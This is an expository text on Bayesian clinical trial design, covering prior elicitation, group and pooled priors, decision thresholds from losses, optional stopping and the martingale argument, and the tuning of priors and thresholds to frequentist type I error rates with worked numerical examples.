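Azzolina, Berchialla and colleagues (2021), in *Prior Elicitation for Use in Clinical Trial Design and Analysis*, searched the literature up to November 2020 and found about 470 articles on prior elicitation, of which 42 concerned clinical trials. About four in five of these 42 fitted a distribution from a standard family such as the normal. Using a standard family is convenient, but it forces the expert's opinion into a shape the statistician picked in advance. Interest has grown. Only two of the 42 articles date from before 2001, and 30 date from 2009 or later.

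Elicitation has grown without becoming much more standardised. Jiang and colleagues list five rare-disease trials that used it, and only one reused an existing method, which came from another trial on the list. Mikkola and colleagues think that elicitation remains uncommon in Bayesian work generally because the methods suit only particular models, the software doesn't connect to the programs that statisticians use, and nobody has produced a famous success. They acknowledge that this explanation rests partly on their own experience. Brownstein (2018), in *Perspective from the Literature on the Role of Expert Judgment*, says that priors more commonly come from pilot data or published values. A subjective Bayesian can use those sources too, if the person whose prior it is believes they are relevant.

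Elicitors must also allow for biases that psychologists have documented for decades, such as anchoring, where an early number pulls later answers towards it. Jiang and colleagues warn that an expert who estimates outcomes with and without a treatment will probably base one estimate on the other, so the analyst should not treat the two estimates as independent.

Overconfidence may be more damaging. In *Deliberation in Guesstimation*, participants gave estimates and reported how uncertain they were, and the spread of their answers was much larger than the uncertainty they reported. Overconfidence can greatly inflate a prior's weight, which is inversely proportional to the square of the standard deviation. If the expert above had placed her quartiles at 0.05 and 0.15 instead of 0 and 0.2, her standard deviation would have halved and her prior's weight would have risen from 45 patients to 182.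 In a trial of 40 patients, her opinion would then count for more than four times as much as the data.

Choosing senior experts doesn't prevent this. Jiang and colleagues cite research by Burgman and others in which years of experience and publication records were poor predictors of accuracy. They recommend giving experts a practice question, such as what the temperature will be at noon tomorrow, and choosing experts who aren't involved in the trial.

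Some designers ignore that last recommendation, which is more excusable in some cases than in others. *Bayesian design and analysis of two-arm cluster randomised trials using assurance* describes SPEEDY, a trial involving ambulance stations, in which the two experts were the trial's own leaders. The statisticians used the experts' priors to calculate the chance that a trial of a given size would succeed. An optimistic prior used that way may waste money on a trial that is too small, but it can't make a useless treatment look effective in the analysis. The two experts declined to guess how much the number of patients would vary between stations, so the statisticians estimated that from staff numbers.

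It is hard to tell whether any of these methods captures what an expert really believes, because there is nothing to compare the answer with. Mikkola and colleagues found very few studies that compared elicitation methods. They also noted that an expert's satisfaction with a prior is a poor test, since the biases that distort the prior can also distort the expert's opinion of it. They suggest training people on data from a known distribution and checking whether elicitation recovers it. That would test the technique, but it wouldn't show that a specialist's beliefs about a new drug are any good.

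Jiang and colleagues would not elicit a prior for the effect of a treatment that no clinician has used, and advise a non-informative prior instead. A strict subjectivist could disagree, because doctors who have never prescribed a drug may still know that most drugs of its type have failed, which gives them a belief about its effect, θ.

### From losses to a threshold

After computing the posterior, the subjective designer sets the threshold for declaring success based on the losses from wrong decisions. Let p be the posterior probability that the drug works, L₁ the loss from approving a drug that does not work, and L₀ the loss from failing to approve one that does. Assume correct decisions have zero loss.

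Approving the drug has an expected loss of L₁ × (1 − p). Not approving it has an expected loss of L₀ × p. Approval is better when L₁(1 − p) < L₀p, which rearranges to

p > L₁ / (L₀ + L₁)

If a false approval is 19 times as bad as a missed benefit, the threshold is the familiar 0.95. A ratio of 4 gives 0.80 and a ratio of 99 gives 0.99. A designer can also use different losses at different looks. Zhou and Ji mention that someone wary of stopping too soon can assign a larger loss to a false success early in the trial.

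The calculation is simple because it uses crude losses, which count missing a tiny benefit as just as bad as missing a cure. Suppose instead that approval brings each future patient a gain of θ, minus a fixed amount c for side effects and expense, measured on the same scale. The expected gain is then the posterior mean minus c, so the analyst approves the drug if the posterior mean exceeds c, and the decision no longer depends on the probability of benefit. After 200 patients with an average of 0.2, the posterior mean was 0.199 with the wide prior and 0.133 with the sceptical one. If c is 0.15, the analyst with the wide prior approves the drug and the analyst with the sceptical prior does not, even though both are at least 98% sure that it works.

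So using a threshold of 0.95 implies a definite opinion about losses, even if the designer chose it out of habit.

### Why the stopping rule drops out

With the prior and the losses settled, the subjective designer can look at the data as often as convenient, because the stopping rule does not appear in the posterior. The report of a trial contains two facts: the outcomes y, and the point t at which the trial stopped. Their joint probability is a product:

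p(t, y | θ) = p(t | y, θ) × p(y | θ)

Suppose the organisers of the running example check the results after 50 patients and again after 200, using the wide prior and a threshold of 0.95. The first 50 outcomes average 0.2, which gives a probability of benefit of 0.919, so they continue. Given those 50 outcomes, the rule required the trial to continue whatever the value of θ, so the first factor is 1 for every θ and leaves the likelihood unchanged. If the organisers had tossed a coin to decide whether to continue, the factor would have been 1/2 for every θ and would have cancelled when they rescaled the posterior to a total of 1.

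Once the outcomes of a trial are known, its stopping time adds no information about the drug. Trials of effective drugs tend to stop sooner, so someone without the outcomes could still learn something about the drug from the stopping time.

Arjas and Gasbarra state that this holds provided that the timing of the looks is fixed in advance or determined by the data collected so far, and does not depend on the unknown parameters in any other way. Zhou and Ji give an example where this condition fails, in which a trial's organisers look at their data early only because another trial of the same drug has just reported a benefit. Such a report is more likely if the drug works, so the early look is itself evidence that it does.

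Suppose, with invented numbers, that the report is eight times as likely if the drug works as if it does not. If the trial's own data give a probability of benefit of 0.90, the odds are 9 to 1. Multiplying by 8 to account for the report gives odds of 72 to 1, or a probability of 0.986. An analyst who left out the reason for the look would give 0.90.

Apart from such cases, the result is very convenient. Zhou and Ji note that organisers may have to halt a trial for unforeseen reasons, as happened in the COVID-19 pandemic, or may want to extend one beyond its planned size. Frequentist calculations then depend on a stopping rule that the trial did not follow, whereas the Bayesian posterior is the same as if the final number of patients had been planned from the start. Many Bayesians justify this by the likelihood principle, which a later section examines.

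### Sampling to a foregone conclusion

Edwards, Lindman and Savage concluded in 1963 that researchers may properly collect data until they have proved or disproved a point, or "until the data collector runs out of time, money, or patience". To many statisticians this seems to permit cheating. They worry that a company could check the results after every patient and simply continue the trial until the posterior probability passes 0.95.

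The statistician Jerome Cornfield discussed this problem in 1966 under the name "sampling to a foregone conclusion". Zhou and Ji calculate that, with the wide prior, a threshold of 0.95 and the data checked after each of up to 1,000 patients, a drug with no effect reaches the threshold 39% of the time.

Berry replied that a Bayesian cannot expect to be persuaded. The posterior probability after the next patient, averaged over the possible results and weighted by how probable the person thinks each one is, equals the probability now. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

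The doctor with the uniform prior starts with a probability of 0.5 that the response rate is above one half. If the first patient responds, that probability rises to 0.75, and if not, it falls to 0.25. She considers both outcomes equally likely, so the average is still 0.5. If the first patient does respond, she gives the next one a 2/3 chance of responding, which would raise her probability to 0.875, and a 1/3 chance of not responding, which would lower it to 0.5. The average is then 2/3 × 0.875 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.75, the same as her probability after the first patient.

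This limits how often she can expect to reach any given level. Suppose she starts at 0.5 and stops when she reaches 0.95 or runs out of patients. The average of her probability at stopping must still be 0.5. If she reaches 0.95 in a fraction f of cases, those cases contribute at least 0.95 × f to the average, so f can't exceed 0.5/0.95, or about 53%. She gave the drug a 50% chance of working, and with unlimited patients she would expect nearly all working drugs to reach 0.95. That leaves at most about 3 percentage points for drugs that don't work. Since those make up half the total, no more than about one in 19 of them ever reaches the threshold.

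The protection is weaker when the probability is already close to the threshold. Zhou and Ji use the example of a trial at 0.94, for which the same calculation allows a chance of up to 0.94/0.95, or about 99%, of eventually reaching 0.95. They add that the expected number of further patients is infinite, because in a few cases the probability never reaches 0.95. A sponsor with money to spare would probably still take that gamble. But the extra patients only turn a 94% probability into a 95% one, and if a decision depends on that difference, the problem is more the threshold than the sampling.

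One in 19 can be right even though the simulations gave 39%, because it is an average over all the ineffective drugs that the wide prior allows for. Most of these drugs do substantial harm and almost never look beneficial for long. The simulated drug has an effect of exactly zero, and the wide prior gives that exact value no probability, so the average does not limit how often such a drug crosses the threshold. With unlimited patients, a drug with no effect would be certain to cross it eventually, even though the prior is a proper probability distribution.

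A person who believes that many drugs do nothing should put that into the prior. For testing an exact value such as θ = 0, Zhou and Ji describe priors that place a lump of probability on it. Suppose the prior gives zero effect a probability of one half and splits the rest evenly between benefit and harm. The probability of benefit then starts at 0.25 and reaches 0.95 in at most 0.25/0.95, or 26%, of cases. The drug has no benefit in at most 5% of those cases, or 1.3% of all cases. Since half of all drugs have zero effect, at most 2.6% of zero-effect drugs can ever reach the threshold, no matter how often anyone looks. The martingale argument therefore succeeds as a defence of a prior that somebody believes, but it is much weaker for a prior that somebody picked because it was vague.

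The martingale argument fails for some priors, such as a flat prior, which gives the same density to every value of θ from minus infinity to infinity. Its total probability is infinite, so it isn't a probability distribution. It therefore can't supply the starting probability or the distribution for the first patient's outcome that the argument needs. Statisticians call such priors improper, and often use them because the posterior is usually an ordinary distribution anyway.

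Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld examined the problem in a 1996 paper, "Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion". To see what can go wrong, suppose a person treats every positive whole number as equally likely for each of two unknown numbers, A and B. If she learns that A is a million, she becomes certain that B is larger, because only finitely many values of B are smaller and infinitely many are larger. The same would happen with any other value of A. If she looked at B first, she would become certain that A was larger. Whoever chooses which number to show her therefore determines which one she will believe is larger.

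De Finetti would not have ruled this person out, because his definition of coherence considers only finite sets of bets, and no finite set guarantees her a loss. She does violate countable additivity, which extends the addition of probabilities to infinitely many alternatives, but de Finetti refused to require it. The protection against foregone conclusions depends on this rule, so a subjective Bayesian who wants that protection has to require countable additivity in addition to coherence.

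## What makes a prior inter-subjective?

The expert whose quartiles led to the prior N(0.1, 0.148²) gave only her own opinion. A trial's prior also has to satisfy other experts, and Arjas and Gasbarra write that it is "never a single subject's guesstimate". This is one reason they prefer "inter-subjective" to "subjective". The other is that "subjective" has a bad reputation.

A prior can pass review by several experts without any of them believing it. For example, a member of a review committee can accept the sceptical prior N(0, 0.1²) as a reasonable basis for a decision while privately expecting a larger effect.

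O'Hagan (2019) keeps the old word "subjective" in the title of *Expert Knowledge Elicitation: Subjective but Scientific*. He holds that judgments are necessarily subjective, but that people should make them as carefully and scientifically as possible. On this view the two words don't conflict, because "subjective" describes where a probability comes from and "scientific" describes how well someone arrived at it.

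The philosopher Donald Gillies means something stronger by "intersubjective". For him, an intersubjective probability is the degree of belief of a social group that has reached a consensus. In 1991 he extended the Dutch book argument from one person to a group to explain why some groups ought to reach a consensus.

### Dutch books against groups

Christensen, who also questioned the link between preferences and beliefs, gave a simple example in 1991. He thinks there is a 25% chance of rain, and his wife thinks there is a 50% chance. A bookmaker offers each of them a bet they consider fair. The husband will lose $3 if it rains and win $1 if it doesn't. The wife will win $2 if it rains and lose $2 if it doesn't. Together they lose $1 whether or not it rains.

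Christensen thought it obvious that spouses may disagree about the weather. He concluded that a sure loss spread over two people, or over one person at two times, doesn't prove that anyone is irrational. Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, side more with Darrell Rowbottom, who replied that a couple with a joint bank account would do well to talk before betting. Easwaran and Stern argue that a group is under pressure to agree when its members share a goal and can coordinate. Gillies had similarly limited his argument to groups with a common purpose and good communication, as Pettigrew (2022) explains in *Should we agree?*.

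These conditions fit a panel of doctors advising one company, but not the company and its regulator, who have no joint account and want different things from the trial. So the group argument gives the panel a reason to settle on one prior, but not the company and the regulator.

Even for the panel, a sure loss on one set of bets is weak evidence, because Pettigrew points out that the same opinions might do very well in other decisions. A better argument considers all the decisions the members might face, or just how accurate their probabilities are. Kopec (2012), in *We ought to agree*, argues that any group whose members disagree can become more accurate by averaging. Suppose we score a probability by its squared distance from the truth, where 1 means it rained and 0 means it didn't. The couple's total error is 0.8125 if it rains and 0.3125 if it doesn't. If both moved to 37.5%, the totals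 would fall to 0.78125 and 0.28125. The couple's total error falls whether or not it rains, but one spouse always moves away from the truth.

People who agree on a prior can still disagree later if they see different evidence. In many trials, a monitoring committee sees confidential interim results that the sponsor's doctors don't. Pettigrew recommends that group members who will receive different evidence and can't share it start from the same prior and each update on what they learn. *Bets on hats* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2011) examines a puzzle in which such a group seems open to a Dutch book, and finds that the Dutch book is flawed.

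### Negotiating one prior

The most direct way to get a shared prior is to bring experts together. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), each expert first makes a private judgment. The experts then discuss their reasons, and a facilitator asks them to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. They don't have to adopt the result as their personal opinion. Rowbottom's *Group level interpretations of probability* (2013) defends a similar idea in philosophy, treating a group's degrees of belief as betting rates that its members agree on.

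Discussion can also reveal that people are answering different questions. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (2017) describes a panel on a drug that nobody had yet tested in patients with the disease in question. When the experts explained their priors, they discovered that they had different patient populations in mind. Averaging their answers with a formula would have hidden the difference. The panel then estimated the probability that the drug had any benefit, followed by the size of any benefit, and the resulting consensus prior had two peaks.

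*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) compared SHELF, in which experts negotiate a shared prior, with two formulas for combining their separate priors. One formula weighted all experts equally, and the other, the Classical Method, gave more weight to experts who did well on questions with known answers. All three approaches outperformed the individual experts on measures of calibration and informativeness, and SHELF did best. This is encouraging for negotiation, but the result comes from a single elicitation, for a clinical trial.

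### Reporting several priors

Pettigrew (2016) notes in *On the accuracy of group credences* that one can also say what a group thinks by listing every member's opinion. The community of priors, which Spiegelhalter developed for clinical trials with Laurence Freedman and Mahesh Parmar in the 1990s, allows a shorter list. The analyst reports results for a few priors from the community instead of one prior per expert.

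In the running example, suppose the sceptical prior is N(0, 0.1²), the enthusiastic prior is N(0.2, 0.1²) and the wide prior N(0, 1) serves as the neutral reference. The enthusiastic prior gives the drug only a 2% chance of being harmful. If patients' outcomes average 0.2, the analyst reports:

| Prior | Posterior mean, 100 patients | Probability of benefit, 100 patients | Probability of benefit, 200 patients |
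|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.100 | 0.921 | 0.990 |
| Reference | 0.198 | 0.977 | 0.998 |
| Enthusiastic | 0.200 | 0.998 | above 0.999 |

With a threshold of 0.95, the sceptic is not convinced after 100 patients but is after 200. A positive result is most persuasive when it convinces the sceptic, and a negative one when it disappoints the enthusiast. The group has agreed only on which priors to consider, which is often easier than agreeing on one. But someone still has to decide whether to approve the drug when the rows of the table lead to different conclusions.

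### One prior for the regulator and one for the sponsor

Arjas and Gasbarra use the regulator's prior to decide when a drug trial has succeeded and the sponsor's prior to decide when it is futile. They do this because the regulator mainly fears approving a useless drug, while the sponsor mainly fears abandoning a good one.

Their rules compare two treatment arms and can include a minimum worthwhile difference, but a simplified version works for the single-arm example. The trial stops for success when the probability of benefit under the regulator's prior reaches 95%, and for futility when the probability under the sponsor's prior falls below 5%. In this example, the regulator uses the sceptical prior and the sponsor uses the enthusiastic one. If the first 100 patients average 0.2, the probability of benefit is 92.1% for the regulator and 99.8% for the sponsor, so the trial continues. Stopping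 for success at this point would require an average above 0.233.

The trial would stop for futility only if the average fell below −0.433. At an average of −0.3, the regulator's probability of benefit is under 2% but the sponsor's is still 24%, so the trial would go on treating patients with a drug that the regulator considers almost certainly harmful. Arjas and Gasbarra's optional rule for stopping an inconclusive trial might not help, because it uses the sponsor's prior to forecast the gains and costs of continuing. A higher futility threshold or a separate safety rule would help, and the parties should probably negotiate one before the trial starts.

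If the parties hold similar views, Arjas and Gasbarra let them use the same prior for both decisions, and call this a consensus prior. This would come close to what Gillies means by intersubjective. If the parties used different priors, they would agree on who makes which decision but still disagree about the drug, so their priors would not be intersubjective in this sense.

### Pooling by formula

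A statistician can also combine several priors mathematically. *Incorporating external information in analyses of clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2013) describes a migraine trial in which 11 investigators each gave a distribution for the improvement in pain relief, and the statisticians used the average of the 11 as the prior. Averaging distributions is called linear pooling. *bayprior* (2026), which presents software for building priors, applies it to two invented experts. One expects a response rate of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and the other expects 0.42 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The pooled prior has a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.109, which is larger than either expert's because it also reflects the difference between their means.

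Logarithmic pooling multiplies the experts' densities instead. For two experts with equal weight, the statistician takes the square root of the product at each value of θ and rescales the result so that the total probability is 1.

Suppose one expert has the sceptical prior N(0, 0.1²), another has the enthusiastic prior N(0.2, 0.1²), and the average observed in 100 patients is 0.2. The statistician can pool the priors and then apply Bayes' rule, or apply Bayes' rule to each prior and then pool the posteriors.

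| Method | Pool, then update: posterior mean | Pool, then update: probability of benefit | Update, then pool: posterior mean | Update, then pool: probability of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.173 | 0.977 | 0.150 | 0.960 |
| Logarithmic | 0.150 | 0.983 | 0.150 | 0.983 |

With linear pooling and a threshold of 0.975, the trial succeeds if the statistician pools before updating and fails if the statistician pools after updating. This is because the data change the experts' weights only when pooling comes first. The enthusiast expected an average of exactly 0.2, and the enthusiast's prior gave that average e times (about 2.7 times) the probability density that the sceptic's did, so the enthusiast's weight rises from 50% to 73%. If the experts update separately, each keeps a weight of 50%.

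Logarithmic pooling gives the same answer whether the experts' priors are pooled before updating or their posteriors are pooled afterward, because both experts multiply their priors by the same likelihood, L. The pooled posterior is proportional to √(p₁L × p₂L), which equals √(p₁p₂) × L, the pooled prior times the likelihood.

A group can lose money by averaging its members' opinions after they update on new evidence rather than before. Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, describe a company board that averages its members' opinions again before every decision. Half the board gives factory A a 2/3 chance of succeeding and factory B a 1/3 chance, and the other half has the figures reversed. Everyone considers the two outcomes independent. A broker offers the board a ticket for $20,000 that pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. All the members give this a 5/9 chance,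 so the board buys it. Factory A then fails, and the broker offers a second ticket for $18,000 that pays $37,000 if B fails too. The members' average probability for that is 1/2, so the board buys again. One of the two tickets is now certain to pay, but the board has spent $38,000 to receive $37,000. If it had averaged its opinions once, at the start, and then used Bayes' rule, it would have given B's failure a 4/9 chance and refused the second ticket.

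Logarithmic pooling avoids this problem but has others. Suppose two experts hold the priors N(0.1, 0.1²) and N(0.2, 0.2²), so both give the drug an 84% chance of working. The logarithmic pool gives it 83%. Russell and colleagues prove that such disagreements are unavoidable for a group of two. Any rule that treats both members equally and gives the same answer in either order must sometimes contradict an opinion they share. The result is worse if the experts hold the priors N(0, 0.1²) and N(1, 0.1²). The logarithmic pool is then N(0.5, 0.1²), which puts about 95% of its probability between 0.3 and 0.7, a range that both experts consider practically impossible. The linear pool would keep both peaks.

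Linear pooling seems the better choice for a trial if the statistician pools the experts' priors once, before data collection, and writes the result into the protocol. The order problem arises only if someone polls the experts again at an interim analysis.

### Letting the data produce agreement

People who can't agree on a prior may still come to agree after seeing data from enough patients. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result of this kind in 1962. Suppose two people watch the same endless series of outcomes, and any event with zero probability for the first person also has zero probability for the second. The second person is then certain that the largest difference between their probabilities for future events will shrink to zero. If they agree on exactly which events have zero probability, both are certain of it.

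The wide and sceptical priors meet this condition, since each gives some probability to every range of effects. A positive long-run average of the outcomes also counts as a future event, so the analysts' probabilities of benefit will converge too, unless the effect is exactly zero. However, the theorem does not specify how quickly they converge, and a small trial may end long before the priors stop mattering.

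Someone who is certain that a drug can't help gives every positive effect zero probability, and no data will change that. Two analysts can also fail to agree in a subtler way, when one uses a prior that puts a lump of probability on an effect of exactly zero and the other uses a wide prior that gives that value no probability. If the drug does nothing, the first analyst will eventually become almost certain of it, and their probability of benefit will fall towards 0. The second analyst's probability of benefit never settles, and whenever they check late in the data collection, it is about equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Both analysts will predict the next patient's outcome almost identically, but they won't agree on whether the drug works.

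The theorem also concerns only outcomes, not their causes. The running example has no comparison group, so one doctor may credit an average of 0.2 to the drug while another thinks the patients would have improved anyway. Data from more patients of the same kind won't settle the doctors' disagreement.

### What agreement is worth

There is reason to expect a group's prior to be better than one person's. Rowbottom (2010), in *The indispensability of intersubjective probability*, mentions that people who interact correct one another's errors and bring more background knowledge. Both advantages depend on the members knowing different things. If they all learned about a drug from the same flawed study, they will agree on its mistake and become more confident in it. Averaging their priors doesn't fix this. If two experts give a useless drug a 95% and an 85% chance of working, settling on 90% reduces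 their total squared error only from 1.625 to 1.62.

Agreement also depends on who is consulted. If a second enthusiast joins the sceptic and the enthusiast in the pooling example, the mean of the linear pool rises from 0.1 to 0.133, although nobody has learned anything new about the drug. In the migraine trial, the sponsor polled the trial's own investigators, who may have been more hopeful than other doctors. Brownstein cites a definition on which the relevant kind of expert is someone who can offer strong justifications for claims in a field. By that definition, a panel's reasons should count for more than the number of members who agree.

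A consensus also doesn't guarantee low error rates. Suppose a whole panel sincerely adopts the enthusiastic prior N(0.2, 0.1²), and the trial has 100 patients, one analysis and a threshold of 0.95. A drug with no effect would be declared a success 37% of the time, regardless of how many people had approved the prior.

Calling a prior "inter-subjective" doesn't change the calculation. The sceptical prior gives a probability of benefit of 0.921 after 100 patients whether it came from one doctor or a committee. The term also doesn't identify just one of Zhou and Ji's three classes, because experts review priors that a designer has tuned to give a 5% type I error rate or matched to earlier trials, and those priors would be inter-subjective too. Renaming the subjective class "inter-subjective" would therefore mostly change its reputation.

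The review behind the label can make a real difference because reviewers can ask for reasons, which coherence does not require. The prior N(5, 0.01²) is coherent, but a competent panel would reject it unless somebody could explain why a drug should have such an enormous effect. O'Hagan's careful subjectivist would want the same explanation without calling the prior inter-subjective. Arjas and Gasbarra would still count a prior as inter-subjective if a committee approved it without asking for reasons, but it would be no better supported than one person's guess.

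## How is a Bayesian design tuned to frequentist error rates?

A frequentist-oriented designer starts with a limit on the type I error rate and finds a prior or threshold that keeps the trial within it, whereas elicitation and expert panels start with what people believe about the drug. Keeping within the limit is hardest in trials with interim analyses.

### How the error rate grows

Zhou and Ji calculated the type I error rate for a trial of up to 1,000 patients with the wide prior N(0, 1), a threshold of 0.95 and equally spaced looks. For comparison, the last row of the table shows the overall error rate if each look had a 5% error rate and used new patients.

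| Number of looks | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type I error rate | 5% | 8% | 13% | 17% | 30% | 39% |
| Rate if looks were independent | 5% | 10% | 23% | 40% | above 99% | above 99% |

With two looks, at 500 and 1,000 patients, a drug with no effect has about a 5% chance of crossing the threshold at each. The second look adds only about 3 percentage points to the chance of crossing at least once, because the first 500 patients supply half of its data, and a trial with favorable results by chance at 500 patients often still has them at 1,000. If the looks were independent, the chance of crossing at least once would be 1 − 0.95², or just under 10%.

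Going from 100 looks to 1,000 adds only 9 points because the organisers then check after every patient, and each look shares nearly all its data with the one before.

All these rates are for a drug with exactly zero effect, which is the worst case among drugs that don't work. A drug that makes patients worse by 0.05, one twentieth of the standard deviation between patients, would pass a single analysis of 1,000 patients in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials.

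Interim looks at which the trial can only stop for futility instead lower the type I error rate, as Zhou and Ji point out, because they end some trials of useless drugs that would later have crossed the efficacy threshold. They also lower power, because they end some trials of effective drugs whose early results are poor.

### Two repairs

Tuning a design requires knowing which results count as a success at each look. Statisticians usually express the results as a z-statistic, here z = ȳ√n, where ȳ is the observed average and n is the number of patients. If the drug has no effect, z follows a standard normal distribution at every look.

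Take a prior N(0, ν²) and write m = 1/ν² for its weight in imaginary patients. The posterior mean is nȳ/(m + n) and the posterior standard deviation is 1/√(m + n). The probability of benefit is above the threshold γ when the mean is more than q standard deviations above zero, where q is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability γ. For a threshold of 0.95, q is 1.645. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives the condition nȳ/√(m + n) > q, and replacing ȳ with z/√n turns it into

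z > q × √(1 + m/n)

The right-hand side is the stopping boundary. A designer can raise it by increasing m, which means a more sceptical prior, or by increasing q, which means a higher threshold. For a trial with five looks, after every 200 patients, Zhou and Ji found that either of these changes brings the type I error rate down from 13% to 5%:

- keep the threshold at 0.95 and shrink the prior to N(0, 0.054²), which has the weight of about 343 patients
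- keep the prior N(0, 1) and raise the threshold to 0.983

The designer finds these numbers by trial and error. They try a value, calculate how often z would cross at least one of the five boundaries if the drug had no effect, and adjust the value until the answer is 5%. In this example a computer can do the calculation almost exactly, because the five z-statistics have a known joint normal distribution. In more complicated trials, the designer usually simulates thousands of trials of a drug with no effect and counts how many meet the criterion for success. With 10,000 simulated trials, an estimated rate of 5% has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points.

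The N(0, 0.1²) prior, the sceptical prior in earlier sections, is not sceptical enough here. With a threshold of 0.95, its boundaries fall from 2.01 at the first look to 1.73 at the last. Each is lower than the matching boundary for N(0, 0.054²), so the type I error rate with N(0, 0.1²) must be above 5%.

### Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming

Frequentists solved the same problem in the 1970s. Stuart Pocock proposed using the same boundary for z at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that starts very high and falls in proportion to 1/√j, where j is the number of the look. Zhou and Ji compare these rules with the tuned Bayesian ones, all with a type I error rate of 5%. The table gives the boundary for z at each look. The column for the untuned design comes from the formula above.

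| Patients so far | Wide prior, threshold 0.95 (untuned) | Wide prior, threshold 0.983 | Prior N(0, 0.054²), threshold 0.95 | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.65 | 2.13 | 2.71 | 2.12 | 3.92 |
| 400 | 1.65 | 2.12 | 2.24 | 2.12 | 2.77 |
| 600 | 1.65 | 2.12 | 2.06 | 2.12 | 2.26 |
| 800 | 1.65 | 2.12 | 1.97 | 2.12 | 1.96 |
| 1,000 | 1.65 | 2.12 | 1.91 | 2.12 | 1.75 |

An average of 0.2 after 200 patients gives z = 2.83, so the trial would stop for success under every rule except O'Brien-Fleming, which requires an average of 0.277.

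The wide prior with a threshold of 0.983 is nearly the same as Pocock's rule. Because the prior has the weight of only one patient, the probability of benefit almost equals the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, so a constant threshold gives a constant boundary on z. Pocock's boundaries therefore translate directly into thresholds of about 0.970 for two looks, 0.983 for five and 0.988 for ten.

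Any other frequentist rule can be translated in the same way if the threshold can vary from look to look. With the wide prior, thresholds of 0.99995, 0.997, 0.988, 0.975 and 0.960 reproduce O'Brien-Fleming. Tuning the prior instead gives a boundary between Pocock's and O'Brien-Fleming's for most of the trial, because the prior acts like a fixed number of imaginary patients, which has the most influence when there are few real ones.

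Frequentists also have a method for trials in which the number of looks may change after the trial starts. They fix in advance how much of the 5% false-positive rate the trial may have used up by the time any given share of patients has enrolled. In the simplest version, each of five equally spaced looks may use up one percentage point. The boundary is then 2.33 at the first look, which a useless drug exceeds 1% of the time, and falls to 1.96 at the last.

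Zhou and Ji also tuned two Bayesian designs whose stopping rules use something other than the probability of benefit. One stops early if, given the data so far, the trial has more than an 80% chance of succeeding at its final analysis. With the prior N(0, 0.063²), this design has a type I error rate of 5%.

The other minimises expected losses, counting a loss of 1 for each extra patient and 1,000 for missing a working drug at the end. Zhou and Ji set the loss for a false success at 34,890 because that gives the target error rate of 5%. A subjective designer would have asked someone how bad a false success would be, and would probably have got a different number.

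### The price in patients

A higher boundary delays success for drugs that work as well as for those that don't. Here is the chance that the trial declares success at the first look, after 200 patients:

| True effect | Untuned | Threshold 0.983 | Prior N(0, 0.054²) | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 88% | 76% | 55% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 41% | 24% | 10% | under 1% |
| 0 | 5% | 1.7% | 0.3% | under 0.01% |

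Stopping later can raise power because the trial gathers more data. In Zhou and Ji's comparison, O'Brien-Fleming has the highest power of the tuned rules at every effect size and needs the most patients on average. Pocock's rule and the raised threshold need the fewest patients and have the lowest power.

The drawback is clearest at the last look. Suppose the average after all 1,000 patients is 0.058, and no earlier look was a success. The wide prior gives a probability of benefit of 0.967, so the drug succeeds if the design planned a single analysis with a threshold of 0.95. With five planned looks it fails under either Bayesian repair, even though the patients, their outcomes and the designer's original opinion of the drug are the same. A frequentist accepts this because the drug had four earlier chances to succeed. Many Bayesians consider it absurd, and a later section discusses whether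 it contradicts their principles.

### What a tuned prior does to the estimate

The two repairs have the same error rate but lead to very different estimates. After 200 patients with an average of 0.2, both designs stop and declare success. With the raised threshold, the estimated effect is 0.199, with a 95% credible interval from 0.061 to 0.337. With the shrunken prior, the estimate is 0.074, with an interval from −0.010 to 0.158, which includes zero despite the declared success and excludes the observed average. This estimate is lower because the prior acts like 343 imaginary patients with no benefit, more than the 200 real ones.

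Some shrinkage is reasonable in a trial that can stop early, because trials that stop at the first look tend to overestimate the effect. If the true effect is 0.1, trials that pass the raised threshold after 200 patients have an average observed effect of about 0.19, and the wide prior barely corrects this. Under the tuned prior, the average estimate in trials that stop at that look is about 0.083, much closer to the true effect.

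But if the true effect is 0.2, the corresponding figures are 0.23 and 0.093, so the tuned prior's figure is far too low. The right amount of shrinkage depends on how large the effects of such drugs usually are, but the tuned prior's shrinkage is set by the number of looks.

Narrowing the prior can also badly damage frequentist properties that the designer did not tune. If the trial enrols a fixed 200 patients, the 95% credible interval from the N(0, 0.054²) prior contains the drug's true effect in about 79% of repetitions when that effect is 0.1, and in about 5% when it is 0.2. A frequentist who asked for a low type I error rate would probably not want such low coverage.

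Zhou and Ji recommend tuning the threshold rather than the prior, because changing the threshold alters only the decision, while changing the prior also alters the posterior reported for the drug. Arjas and Gasbarra reject tuning altogether but agree that changing the threshold is less bad, though they add that it brings back the penalty for interim looks at the data. The advice seems right for anyone who will publish the posterior. It matters less for someone who will publish only "success" or "failure", who mainly has to choose between a constant boundary and one that starts high.

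### When the prior contains real information

Tuning has a stranger consequence if the prior summarises evidence about the drug. Suppose three designers each plan a single analysis of 200 patients, and each sets the threshold to give a type I error rate of 2.5%:

| Prior | Threshold needed | Average needed for success |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical, N(0, 0.1²) | 0.945 | 0.139 |
| Wide, N(0, 1) | 0.975 | 0.139 |
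| Enthusiastic, N(0.2, 0.1²) | 0.997 | 0.139 |

All three trials succeed on the same data, because the sceptic's lower threshold and the enthusiast's higher one cancel out their priors. With several looks and a constant threshold, the prior still affects how hard it is to succeed at early looks compared with late ones, but a useless drug's overall chance of success stays where the designer fixed it.

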